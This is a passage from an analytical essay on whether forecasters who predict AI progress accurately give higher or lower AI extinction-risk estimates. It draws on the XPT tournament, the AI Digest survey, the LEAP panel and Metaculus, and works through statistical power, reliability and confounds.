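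| Reliability of accuracy scores | A true correlation of 0.3 shows up as | Chance that it is significant | True correlations still plausible after a result of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 19% | −0.53 to 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 48% | −0.31 to 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 70% | −0.24 to 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 88% | −0.19 to 0.19 |

In the second row, a true correlation of 0.31 would mean that the most skilled quarter of forecasters gave extinction estimates about six times as high as those of the least skilled quarter. That is nearly as large as the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters that started the debate. If the scores are this noisy, FRI's result rules out a very strong link between skill and extinction estimates, in either direction, but it doesn't rule out a link large enough to matter.

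Whether 0.3 is a fair guess depends on how consistent people are from one question to the next. If r is the average correlation between people's scores on two different questions, and each person answers k questions, then

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 38 questions, a reliability of 0.3 corresponds to an r of only 0.011, which means that someone's accuracy on one question barely predicts their accuracy on another. An r that low is plausible because the XPT's questions had little in common, and expecting fast technological progress helped people on AI and hurt them on hydrogen. If r were 0.05, though, the reliability would be 0.67. The reliability could also be lower than 0.3 for some people, because FRI assigned them random subsets of the shorter-run questions and some probably have far fewer than 38 scored forecasts. For someone with 20, an r of 0.011 gives a reliability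 of 0.18.

More questions will resolve in 2030. If that doubled the number of resolved questions to 76 and r stayed at 0.011, the reliability would rise from 0.3 to 0.46. The chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would rise from 48% to 66%, which still leaves about a one-in-three chance of missing it.

How well the new questions can separate the two groups also depends on how much their forecasts differ. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) exists. The superforecasters put this at 1% and the domain experts at 9%. If it happens, it will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if it doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1 (99% against 91%). Both groups expected about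 two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so that question can do little to separate them whatever happens.

### One score for several subjects

The main limit of FRI's test is that the accuracy score is based on 38 questions that cover bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI. FRI's summary doesn't give the most relevant number, which would be the correlation between accuracy on the AI questions alone and estimates of AI extinction risk.

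A pooled score could easily hide a link that exists only for AI. Suppose that 4 of the 38 questions are about AI and that every question counts equally, with scores standardised to a variance of 1. People who do well on one AI question tend to do well on the others, so let the correlation between any two of them be 0.5. Let the other 34 questions be unrelated to one another, to the AI questions and to extinction estimates. The sum of the four AI scores then has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10, and the sum of the other scores has a variance of 34. The AI questions provide 10/44 of the total. If accuracy on AI had a correlation of 0.3 with extinction estimates, the pooled score would have a correlation of

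0.3 × √(10/44) = 0.14

This correlation is just small enough that a sample of 169 people can't distinguish it from zero. The example is simplified, and FRI may have counted more than four questions as AI questions, which would make the pooled correlation larger. Still, risk estimates could correlate moderately with accuracy on AI questions even if they show no detectable correlation with accuracy across all questions.

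The other questions may also have lowered the correlation. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and on such questions the lowest forecasts get the best scores. Suppose half the participants gave a disaster a 1% chance, the other half gave it 5%, and it didn't happen. Their Brier scores would be 0.0001 and 0.0025, which are both excellent and only trivially different. But if the scorer standardises scores separately for each question, the two halves end up two standard deviations apart, because that small difference is the only variation in the scores. The people who answered 5% then look much less accurate, although one non-event is almost no evidence that 5% was too high.

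This could matter for extinction estimates because people who worry about one risk tend to worry about others. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also gave higher ones, on average, for biological risks and nuclear weapon use. If the same people gave somewhat higher chances to nearer-term disasters, they would have lost a little accuracy each time a disaster didn't happen. Accuracy would then be negatively correlated with worry about AI even if all the participants understood AI equally well.

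The AI questions might have had the opposite effect. AI progressed faster than most people expected, so these questions favoured forecasters who expected fast progress, and someone who expects powerful AI soon has more reason to fear it. FRI's near-zero correlation pools both sets of questions, so it can't show whether two real correlations of opposite sign roughly cancelled out or accuracy was unrelated to risk estimates in both sets.

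Some indirect evidence suggests a weak link for the AI questions. Before the forecasts were scored, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried. The two groups' median forecasts on the short-run questions hardly differed. Karger also thought that experts with high and low forecasts for the cost of the largest AI training run didn't disagree that much about risk.

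These remarks were about forecasts rather than accuracy, but on the AI questions the higher of two forecasts was usually the more accurate one, because the outcomes were higher than most participants expected. If the worried and the unworried made similar forecasts about AI, their accuracy on those questions must have been similar too. In the published paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues similarly found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

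Karger's explanation is that people near the start of a curve can't easily tell whether it will stay flat or rise sharply. Two forecasters can expect very different things by 2060 and still give the same forecast for 2024. If so, the short-run questions were unlikely to separate forecasters who were worried about AI from those who weren't. Recruiting more participants would have let FRI estimate the correlation more precisely, but a precise estimate of zero would mostly reflect how little the two groups disagreed about 2024.

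I would still want to see the AI-only correlation, because two groups can have the same median forecast for a benchmark but give different probabilities to a very high score, and many of the actual results were very high. The AI-only correlation would also need careful interpretation. If every pair of the four questions had a correlation of 0.5, the formula above would give a high reliability of 0.8, but that would only mean that people's four scores agree with one another. They would agree just as well if they all measured how fast someone expected AI to improve. Reliability calculated across all participants would also partly reflect the difference between the two camps rather than differences in individual skill.

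### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scores had already shown a much clearer pattern. The people who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of AI extinction risk. FRI reported in its 2023 announcement that they also gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction risk from all sources.

The differences in extinction estimates were large for 2050 as well as 2100. For AI extinction by 2050, Hadshar gives a median of 0.002% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, against 0.03% among all superforecasters. Among AI experts, the median was 0.08% for the top fifth and 1.1% for the whole group. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the difference was large among experts, with 3% for the best-scoring and 12% for the whole group, but small among superforecasters, with 1.82% for the best-scoring and 2.13% for the whole group.

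The top fifths contain only 16 superforecasters and 5 experts. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, as assumed earlier, the 95% interval extends about a factor of 4 in each direction for the median of 16 people and about a factor of 11 for the median of 5. For extinction by 2100, the interval around the top superforecasters' 0.088% would then reach almost to the 0.38% for superforecasters in general, and the interval around the top experts' 0.24% would reach almost to 3%. The exact medians are therefore too imprecise to rely on. The general pattern is more reliable, because FRI found it in both groups and for every source of risk.

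However, reciprocal scores only measure how accurately someone predicts other people's forecasts. Suppose Carla thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but correctly guesses that the superforecasters will say about 0.4% and the experts about 3%. She gets an almost perfect reciprocal score. David thinks the chance is 0.4% and assumes that everyone agrees with him, so he scores well on the superforecasters and badly on the experts. Carla's score is better than David's, and it would be just as good if the true risk were 50% or zero, because it doesn't depend on what AI actually does.

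The question about the MATH benchmark, which has since resolved, illustrates the danger. Most XPT participants expected slow progress on it. Someone who correctly guessed their forecasts would have been excellent at predicting the other participants, but badly wrong about MATH if they had adopted the crowd's view as their own.

Worried people might get lower reciprocal scores partly because people tend to start from their own opinion when they guess what others think. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be. For example, someone who puts extinction at 20% would guess about 8% if their guess fell halfway, in log-odds, between their own view and the experts' actual median of 3%. They would lose points because their guess is far from that median, whether or not the median is an accurate estimate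 of the risk.

Projecting one's own views onto others can't be the full explanation, because it should also hurt people whose estimates are far below everyone else's. Someone at 0.1% who goes halfway to the experts' median on a log scale will guess about 0.5%, which is too low by a factor of more than five. If everyone did this equally, people with middling estimates would be the best predictors. But the top fifth of superforecasters gave estimates well below the median of either camp. Perhaps the sceptics knew that other people were more worried and allowed for it, while the worried didn't realise how many sceptics there were. The small sample could also account for some of the pattern.

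Hadshar argues that if reciprocal scores correlate with real accuracy, the low extinction estimates of people with good reciprocal scores deserve more weight. This is compatible with FRI's 2025 result, even though the people who did well on actual outcomes weren't less worried than the rest. Suppose that reciprocal scores have a correlation of −0.3 with extinction estimates and 0.3 with real accuracy, and that accuracy has no other connection with worry. The correlation between accuracy and extinction estimates would then be −0.3 × 0.3, or −0.09, which the XPT is too small to detect reliably.

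FRI can now test this more directly because it has reciprocal scores and accuracy scores for many of the same people. It can check whether those who were good at predicting their peers were also good at predicting events, separately for AI and for everything else. A strong correlation on the AI questions would give the low estimates of the best reciprocal scorers some support that they currently lack. If the correlation were close to zero, the reciprocal scores would mainly measure how well people knew the other forecasters.

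## Repeating the comparison with newer panels and platforms

The XPT left open whether people who are accurate about AI in particular give higher or lower risk estimates. Answering this requires a large group of forecasters, many AI questions with fixed dates, and a risk estimate from each person. Two newer projects have collected all of this: a survey by the website AI Digest, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI started in 2025. Their published results compare accuracy by question, by camp and by how soon people expect human-level AI, but apparently not by risk estimate.

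### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI systems, invited people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they reached 421 respondents through Twitter, a mailing list and their own contacts. Respondents could skip any question.

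Most of the forecasters were new to the field and worried about AI. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found that 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that its effects would be extremely bad.

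That last figure isn't comparable with the XPT's extinction estimates. AI Digest asked how likely it was that the overall impact of HLMI would be "extremely negative for humanity in the long run". The question doesn't specify a deadline or a death toll, and it assumes that HLMI arrives. Someone who feared a permanent dictatorship but thought extinction very unlikely could reasonably have answered 30%.

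The median forecasts compare with the outcomes as follows:

| Question for the end of 2025 | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
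| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI rates its models' cybersecurity risk medium or higher | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates model autonomy risk medium or higher | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates persuasion risk high | Medium | 40% chance | None (OpenAI dropped the category) |
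| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than the XPT's, though they covered only one year. They are also a fairer test of individuals, because expecting fast progress didn't always improve a respondent's score. A respondent who was more bullish than the median on every question would have scored better on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, but worse on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. All the questions also had the same fixed date, which removes the early-resolution bias.

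The respondents judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. Between 111 and 149 of them, depending on the question, gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. When Epoch AI's figures for the seven numerical questions are pooled, the ranges contained the answer 77% of the time. They did worst on revenue, at 58%, partly because AI Digest's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Even someone who knew that total and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

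As in the XPT with Minerva, timing affected the scores. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. That was higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. A fair ranking would compare early respondents only with each other, or at least adjust for the date of each response.

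The questions about OpenAI's risk ratings come closest to the subject of catastrophe, and the respondents did poorly on them despite being very worried about AI. On the three that resolved, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The largest error was on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Epoch AI found from the respondents' explanations that many doubted AI could invent a new threat. But OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered giving someone with basic training real help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI's models reached that level.

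Resolving that question also took some judgement. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and a month later Binksmith and colleagues said they would have to treat the question as ambiguous. It later resolved as yes. Someone who had given it 60% therefore gets a Brier score of 0.16, and someone who had given it 10% gets 0.81 (lower is better). It seems likely that worried respondents gave higher probabilities, and if so, the organisers' decision alone could change whether they look more accurate.

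### Scores by timelines

Epoch AI published one comparison between respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. On the five benchmark questions, the first group had a mean score of −0.014 and the second had a mean of 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from around −6 to 2. The second group also had the higher median, 0.088 compared with 0.023. The difference in means has a p-value of 0.39, so two equally accurate groups would differ by at least this much about 39% of the time.

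The p-value also gives a rough idea of how large a difference the survey could have missed. A p-value of 0.39 means that the difference in means, 0.073, is 0.86 standard errors. One standard error is therefore about 0.085, and the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.24. If about 400 people split evenly between the groups, the standard deviation of individual scores was about 0.85, so the people with later timelines were between 0.11 standard deviations worse and 0.28 better. This rules out a large advantage for either group on these benchmarks.

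But this comparison divides people by when they expect HLMI, not by how dangerous they think it will be. Someone who expects it in 2028 may be less worried than someone who expects it in 2045, for example because they trust companies to control it. Timelines aren't even a reliable guide to what people expect from benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects human-level AI to take decades. One crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

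Even a strong link between timelines and risk estimates would leave the main question open. Write A for accuracy, T for timelines and R for risk estimates. Once two of the correlations are known, the third has to lie within

r(A,R) = r(A,T) × r(T,R) ± √[(1 − r(A,T)²)(1 − r(T,R)²)]

Epoch AI found almost no relationship between accuracy and timelines. Suppose there is none, and that timelines and risk estimates have a correlation of −0.5, so forecasters who give earlier dates tend to give higher risk estimates. The correlation between accuracy and risk estimates could then be anything from −0.87 to 0.87. A value near either end would be surprising, but the timelines result does almost nothing to rule out a moderate correlation.

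AI Digest has the data for a direct test. For each question, Binksmith and colleagues plotted the forecasts of respondents with different risk estimates. They also wrote that the background questions would show which groups forecast 2025 best, including a comparison of respondents with high and low risk estimates. Now that the outcomes are known, the plots can show which group's typical forecast was closer, but not how accurate its individual members were. Epoch AI's analysis and the summary in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* break down scores only by timelines.

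A direct test would have decent power. If 400 people answered the risk question, about 300 gave more than 10% and about 100 gave 10% or less. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.32 standard deviations between these groups, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 63rd percentile. Using the exact risk estimates instead of two groups would increase the power. However, someone who gave 8% would be in the low group here but well above the AI experts' median in the XPT. The survey can be used to compare people who gave 5% with people who gave 50%, but probably too few gave less than 1% to learn much about the disagreement between the XPT's camps.

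The leaderboard includes anecdotal evidence from staff of AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon endangers humanity. Among the staff who agreed to be named, Jonas Vollmer ranked 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo ranked 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3. All three gained most on Cybench, where AI improved faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which grew more slowly than the median forecast. They lost most on benchmarks where they had overestimated progress. So someone can hold a very alarming view of AI and still forecast the next year well. But these three forecast AI professionally, so their ranks are weak evidence about worried people in general.

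AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI research. It closed on 25 January 2026, and nobody can score it properly until the year is over. The new survey adds questions, and it would also allow a direct estimate of the scores' reliability, which had to be guessed for the XPT. The estimate would be the correlation between the 2025 and 2026 scores of people who took part in both years.

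### The LEAP panel and its record so far

LEAP is much closer to the XPT in design, but it concentrates on AI, and its participants get new questions every month. At launch it had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the experts as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential people in policy. The superforecasters qualified in the same geopolitical tournaments as before or on a public forecasting site that grew out of them. Most of the public group had taken part in earlier studies, and FRI weights the group's answers to match the US population.

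For most numerical questions, panelists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. The disagreement matters because accuracy can be related to risk estimates only if people's forecasts differ. In the XPT, worried and unworried participants made very similar short-run forecasts.

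Many of the questions run to the end of 2026 or to 2030, but AI has already passed several of the medians:

| Question | Median forecasts | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
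| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath and revenue outcomes come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, also graded his own forecasts there. He had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. The median LEAP expert's forecast was also too low, but not every expert's was. In 2025, 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of at least 90% for 2030.

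LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, five years ahead of the median. Todd gives 53% by the end of that year. A reader of FRI's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% is five of them and 53% would be eight. Each extra problem adds nearly seven points, so small differences here are a poor basis for ranking forecasters, but both scores are far above 14%.

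METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the record at the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts between 3 and 3.5 hours for all three groups surveyed. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's median and just below those of the other two groups, with more than seven months left in the year. Todd's forecast of 6 hours was still on track in October. We won't know which forecasts were too high until the end of the year.

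On one adoption question, the error came partly from the data FRI supplied. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the real figure was 5.7%. FRI had shown panelists a starting value of 2% for late 2024, taken from an early version of a paper. The revised version implied about 4.1%. A panelist who expected the share to double in a year would have answered 4% and would now look too pessimistic, even though they expected faster growth than took place.

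FRI also asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven questions chosen in 2000 as the most important open ones in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance, a quarter gave more than 81%, and a quarter gave less than 30%. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the question resolves as yes, a forecast of 81% will have a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 30% will have 0.49, so this question would separate panelists far more than most benchmarks do. Like the Olympiad question, it is one-sided, because it could resolve as yes before 2040 but not as no.

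Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that experts did somewhat better, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Like those leaders, the AI 2027 scenario predicted faster overall progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the speed they predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's figures.

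Which camp expects faster AI progress is less settled than Todd's summary suggests. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Superforecasters also gave the earliest date of any group for AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) test of AI systems as forecasters. Their median was 2028, a figure that Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes from FRI while disputing FRI's summary of the results. By July 2026, AI had likely matched superforecasters, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

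Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds more than experts did. In both 2025 and 2026, FRI asked 264 experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 means the technology of a decade and 8 means the technology of a century. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points, to 7.89, and the experts' by 0.20, to 8.06. The two averages are now so close that comparing the groups would reveal little about how accuracy relates to worry about AI.

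### Linking LEAP's scores to its risk estimates

FRI has said it wants to make this kind of comparison. After noting that the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, it wrote that it was "excited to identify the forecasters who were most accurate" and see what they believed about other topics. It does not appear to have published such a comparison by early December 2026.

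The risk estimates needed for this comparison have been available since June. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports panelists' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as in the XPT. The experts' median estimate was 5% by 2100, lower if AI progress is slow and higher if it is rapid. The AI experts in the XPT had given 12%, though FRI recruited the two groups differently.

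The closest evidence so far comes from Murphy and colleagues, who checked whether careless respondents explained why the public expected slower AI progress than experts did. They compared accurate and inaccurate forecasters among members of the public whose forecasts FRI had scored in other studies. Neither group systematically expected more or less progress than the other. However, the check used a measure of skill from outside AI, much like the XPT's pooled score, and looked at expected progress instead of risk.

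Repeating that check with the catastrophe estimates would need no new questions. If there were no real link, the correlation in a sample of 1,400 people would fall within ±0.05 of zero 95% of the time, compared with ±0.15 in the XPT. But the public's answers about tiny probabilities are very unstable, as FRI's experiment with the list of rare events showed.

FRI could begin by comparing the 23% of experts whose median forecast for FrontierMath was at least 90% (about 78 of the 339) with the other 261. If all 339 gave catastrophe estimates, and the standard deviation of those estimates is a factor of ten in odds, FRI would have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.3-fold difference in odds between the two groups, averaging each group's estimates in log-odds. This is a crude test, since a forecast on one benchmark mostly reflects how fast someone expected AI to improve. But it would take only an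 afternoon and be more relevant than anything available from the XPT.

A full comparison would combine many questions. Suppose 30 AI questions have resolved, and people's scores on any two of them have an average correlation of 0.05. The formula used for the XPT gives a reliability of 0.61. If the catastrophe estimates have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.21. With 264 people, FRI would detect it about 93% of the time, compared with 48% for the XPT under the assumptions made there. The 0.05 is a guess, but it should be easier to reach when all the questions are about AI.

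The timing of the risk estimates could distort the result. XPT participants gave theirs in 2022, years before anyone scored their near-term forecasts. LEAP panelists gave theirs in May and June 2026, after AI had already passed some of their benchmark forecasts. Someone who had expected slow progress might have noticed the error and become more worried. That would bring the estimates of accurate and inaccurate panelists closer together and could hide a real difference. FRI could reduce the problem by scoring panelists only on outcomes that became known after June 2026. Many questions about the end of 2026 meet that condition, including ones on data centres, company valuations and losses from cybercrime, where expecting fast AI progress won't always have led to accurate forecasts.

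FRI would also have to leave out some of LEAP's most prominent questions, because forecasters scored on them would get credit for predicting the panel's opinions, which is also the problem with reciprocal scores. For example, FRI asked how likely it was that panelists in 2030 would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement, objected that FRI had presented the answers as ordinary probabilities of each scenario, and FRI changed the wording. Similarly, the question about artificial general intelligence resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that such AI exists.

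### Metaculus and AI forecasters

Metaculus has had far more forecasters than either project, and it keeps records of how well each one did. Researchers already use those records to identify skilled forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) used 464 Metaculus questions to compare AI models with users whom the site identifies as top performers from past tournaments. Metaculus also pays a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, to compete with AI systems. In one contest, described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, they answered 99 questions on subjects from elections to AI.

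In the latest round, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual AI system. These contests produce individual scores, but they compare people with AI systems and don't relate anyone's score to their views on catastrophe. Data on the Pros alone couldn't settle the question anyway, because a correlation among ten people has to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to stand out from chance, and Metaculus chose all ten for being good forecasters.

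The wider user base would be more useful. An analyst could take everyone who has forecast at least 20 resolved AI questions, score them against others who answered the same questions, and look up their forecasts on long-range questions about AI catastrophe. Because users choose what to forecast, the analyst would have to estimate question difficulty and forecaster skill together. It would also be best to use only forecasts updated within the same few months, since someone who put the risk at 2% in 2021 and never came back may have changed their mind.

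Results for whole platforms can't replace this comparison, because a crowd can be well calibrated whether its most accurate members are the most worried about AI extinction or the least. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

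AI systems themselves now offer an odd sort of comparison, since they forecast about as well as superforecasters and will answer any number of questions about catastrophe. In September 2026 FRI asked four leading models for their estimates, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the medians beside those of LEAP's experts:

| AI catastrophe by | Four AI models | LEAP experts |
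|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models give higher risk estimates at every date, but four models are too few to show how accuracy relates to those estimates. Their estimates also vary considerably, from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050, and FRI chose the models for their general ability, not their forecasting scores. Because they were trained on much of the same text, including a lot of writing about AI risk, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts would be. FRI could ask the same questions of the many weaker models it has scored on ForecastBench and see whether the estimates rise or fall with accuracy. To keep the comparison fair, it would have to give all the models the same recent news, because the better forecasters are mostly newer models, whose training data covers more of AI's progress.

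## Separating skill from selection and interest in AI

If FRI compares LEAP panelists' accuracy with their catastrophe estimates, the correlation may differ from zero for reasons that have little to do with forecasting skill. For example, worried people may read more AI news, or the organisers may have invited two very different kinds of people. Researchers can usually predict which way such a confound would push the correlation, and FRI already holds much of the data needed to check for it.

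### Camp membership

The correlation between accuracy and extinction estimates across a whole tournament depends both on how the two are related within each camp and on how far apart the camps are. The distance between the camps can produce a correlation by itself. Suppose accuracy is unrelated to extinction estimates among both experts and superforecasters, and the two camps are the same size. Suppose also that experts average 0.5 standard deviations higher on accuracy and 2 units higher in the log-odds of extinction, close to the XPT's final gap of 2.09. Within each camp, accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 1 and extinction estimates have one of 1.5.

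The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. When a share p of the people belong to one camp and the rest to the other,

pooled covariance = within-camp covariance + p(1 − p) × accuracy gap × risk gap

In the example this is 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.25. Dividing by the two pooled standard deviations turns it into a correlation. The gaps stretch these a little, to √(1 + 0.25 × 0.5²) = 1.03 for accuracy and √(1.5² + 0.25 × 2²) = 1.80 for risk, so

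pooled correlation = 0.25 / (1.03 × 1.80) = 0.13

An analyst who pooled the two camps would see a modest positive correlation between accuracy and worry, even though accuracy doesn't predict worry within either camp. The pooled correlation can even have the wrong sign. If the more accurate members of each camp were slightly less worried (a correlation of −0.1), the pooled correlation would still be about +0.05.

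We can correct for differences between camps by subtracting the camp's average accuracy from each person's score and the camp's average log-odds from the log-odds of each person's extinction estimate, then correlating the results. An expert who scores 0.75 in a camp that averages 0.25 counts as 0.5 better than their peers. In the example, this correctly reduces the correlation to zero. The correction loses almost no precision because it still uses everyone's data.

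In 2024, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could check whether the more accurate members of each camp were more or less concerned. FRI's published quartiles combine the camps. This probably had little effect on the overall null result, because FRI found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups. With a risk gap of 2.09, that would add about 0.05 to the correlation. Combining the camps could matter more for the AI questions, where the experts did better on all four headline outcomes. In a sample the size of the XPT's, an accuracy gap of about 0.56 standard deviations could produce a significant correlation even if accuracy and concern were unrelated within each camp.

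The problem is bigger in LEAP because it includes 1,400 members of the public. Suppose they score 1.8 standard deviations below the other 399 panelists, roughly as the public did in the XPT. Suppose also that the other panelists' catastrophe estimates are 1 unit higher in log-odds. Pooling everyone would then give a correlation of 0.16 between scores and estimates, even if the two were unrelated within each group. If the public's estimates were 1 unit higher instead, the correlation would be −0.16.

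Dividing participants into only superforecasters and experts may also be too coarse. FRI's full report lists 80 experts in the XPT: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 each on biological and nuclear risk, and 9 on climate. An AI researcher and a climate scientist probably differ in both their accuracy on AI questions and their concern about AI, so the correction should also account for speciality. The labels are imperfect too. In comments on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covered the tournament, one participant with a PhD in machine learning said they had taken part as a superforecaster. Another said they weren't a superforecaster but believed FRI had counted them as one.

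The correction can also remove a real link between accuracy and worry. If experts both score well and worry because they understand AI better, the gap between the camps is part of that link. But two camps provide only one comparison, and they differ in age, profession and social circle as well as in knowledge. A link that also appears within the camps would be much better evidence.

### Interest in AI

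People who fear AI have a reason to follow it closely. They read the papers, notice new benchmark records and may know people at the labs, which helps them forecast next year's benchmark results but doesn't make their fear correct. An investor who expects AI to make everyone rich has a reason to read the same papers and would gain the same advantage.

Interest in AI pushes the correlation between accuracy and extinction estimates upwards. If interest has a correlation of 0.5 with both accuracy on AI questions and extinction estimates, and nothing else connects them, accuracy and extinction estimates will have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That would be significant in the XPT. The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed in interest. According to the full report by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year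 working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. A reader of FRI's announcement also quotes figures showing that about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people treat AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

An analyst who has measured interest can remove its effect with a partial correlation. Write A for accuracy, R for risk estimates and I for interest:

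partial r(A,R) = [r(A,R) − r(A,I) × r(R,I)] / √[(1 − r(A,I)²)(1 − r(R,I)²)]

With the numbers above, the numerator is 0.25 − 0.25, so the partial correlation is zero. This only works if interest is measured well. If the analyst uses a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlations of interest with accuracy and risk fall from 0.5 to about 0.35, and the partial correlation is 0.14. More than half of the spurious link remains, and it looks more convincing because the analyst has controlled for interest.

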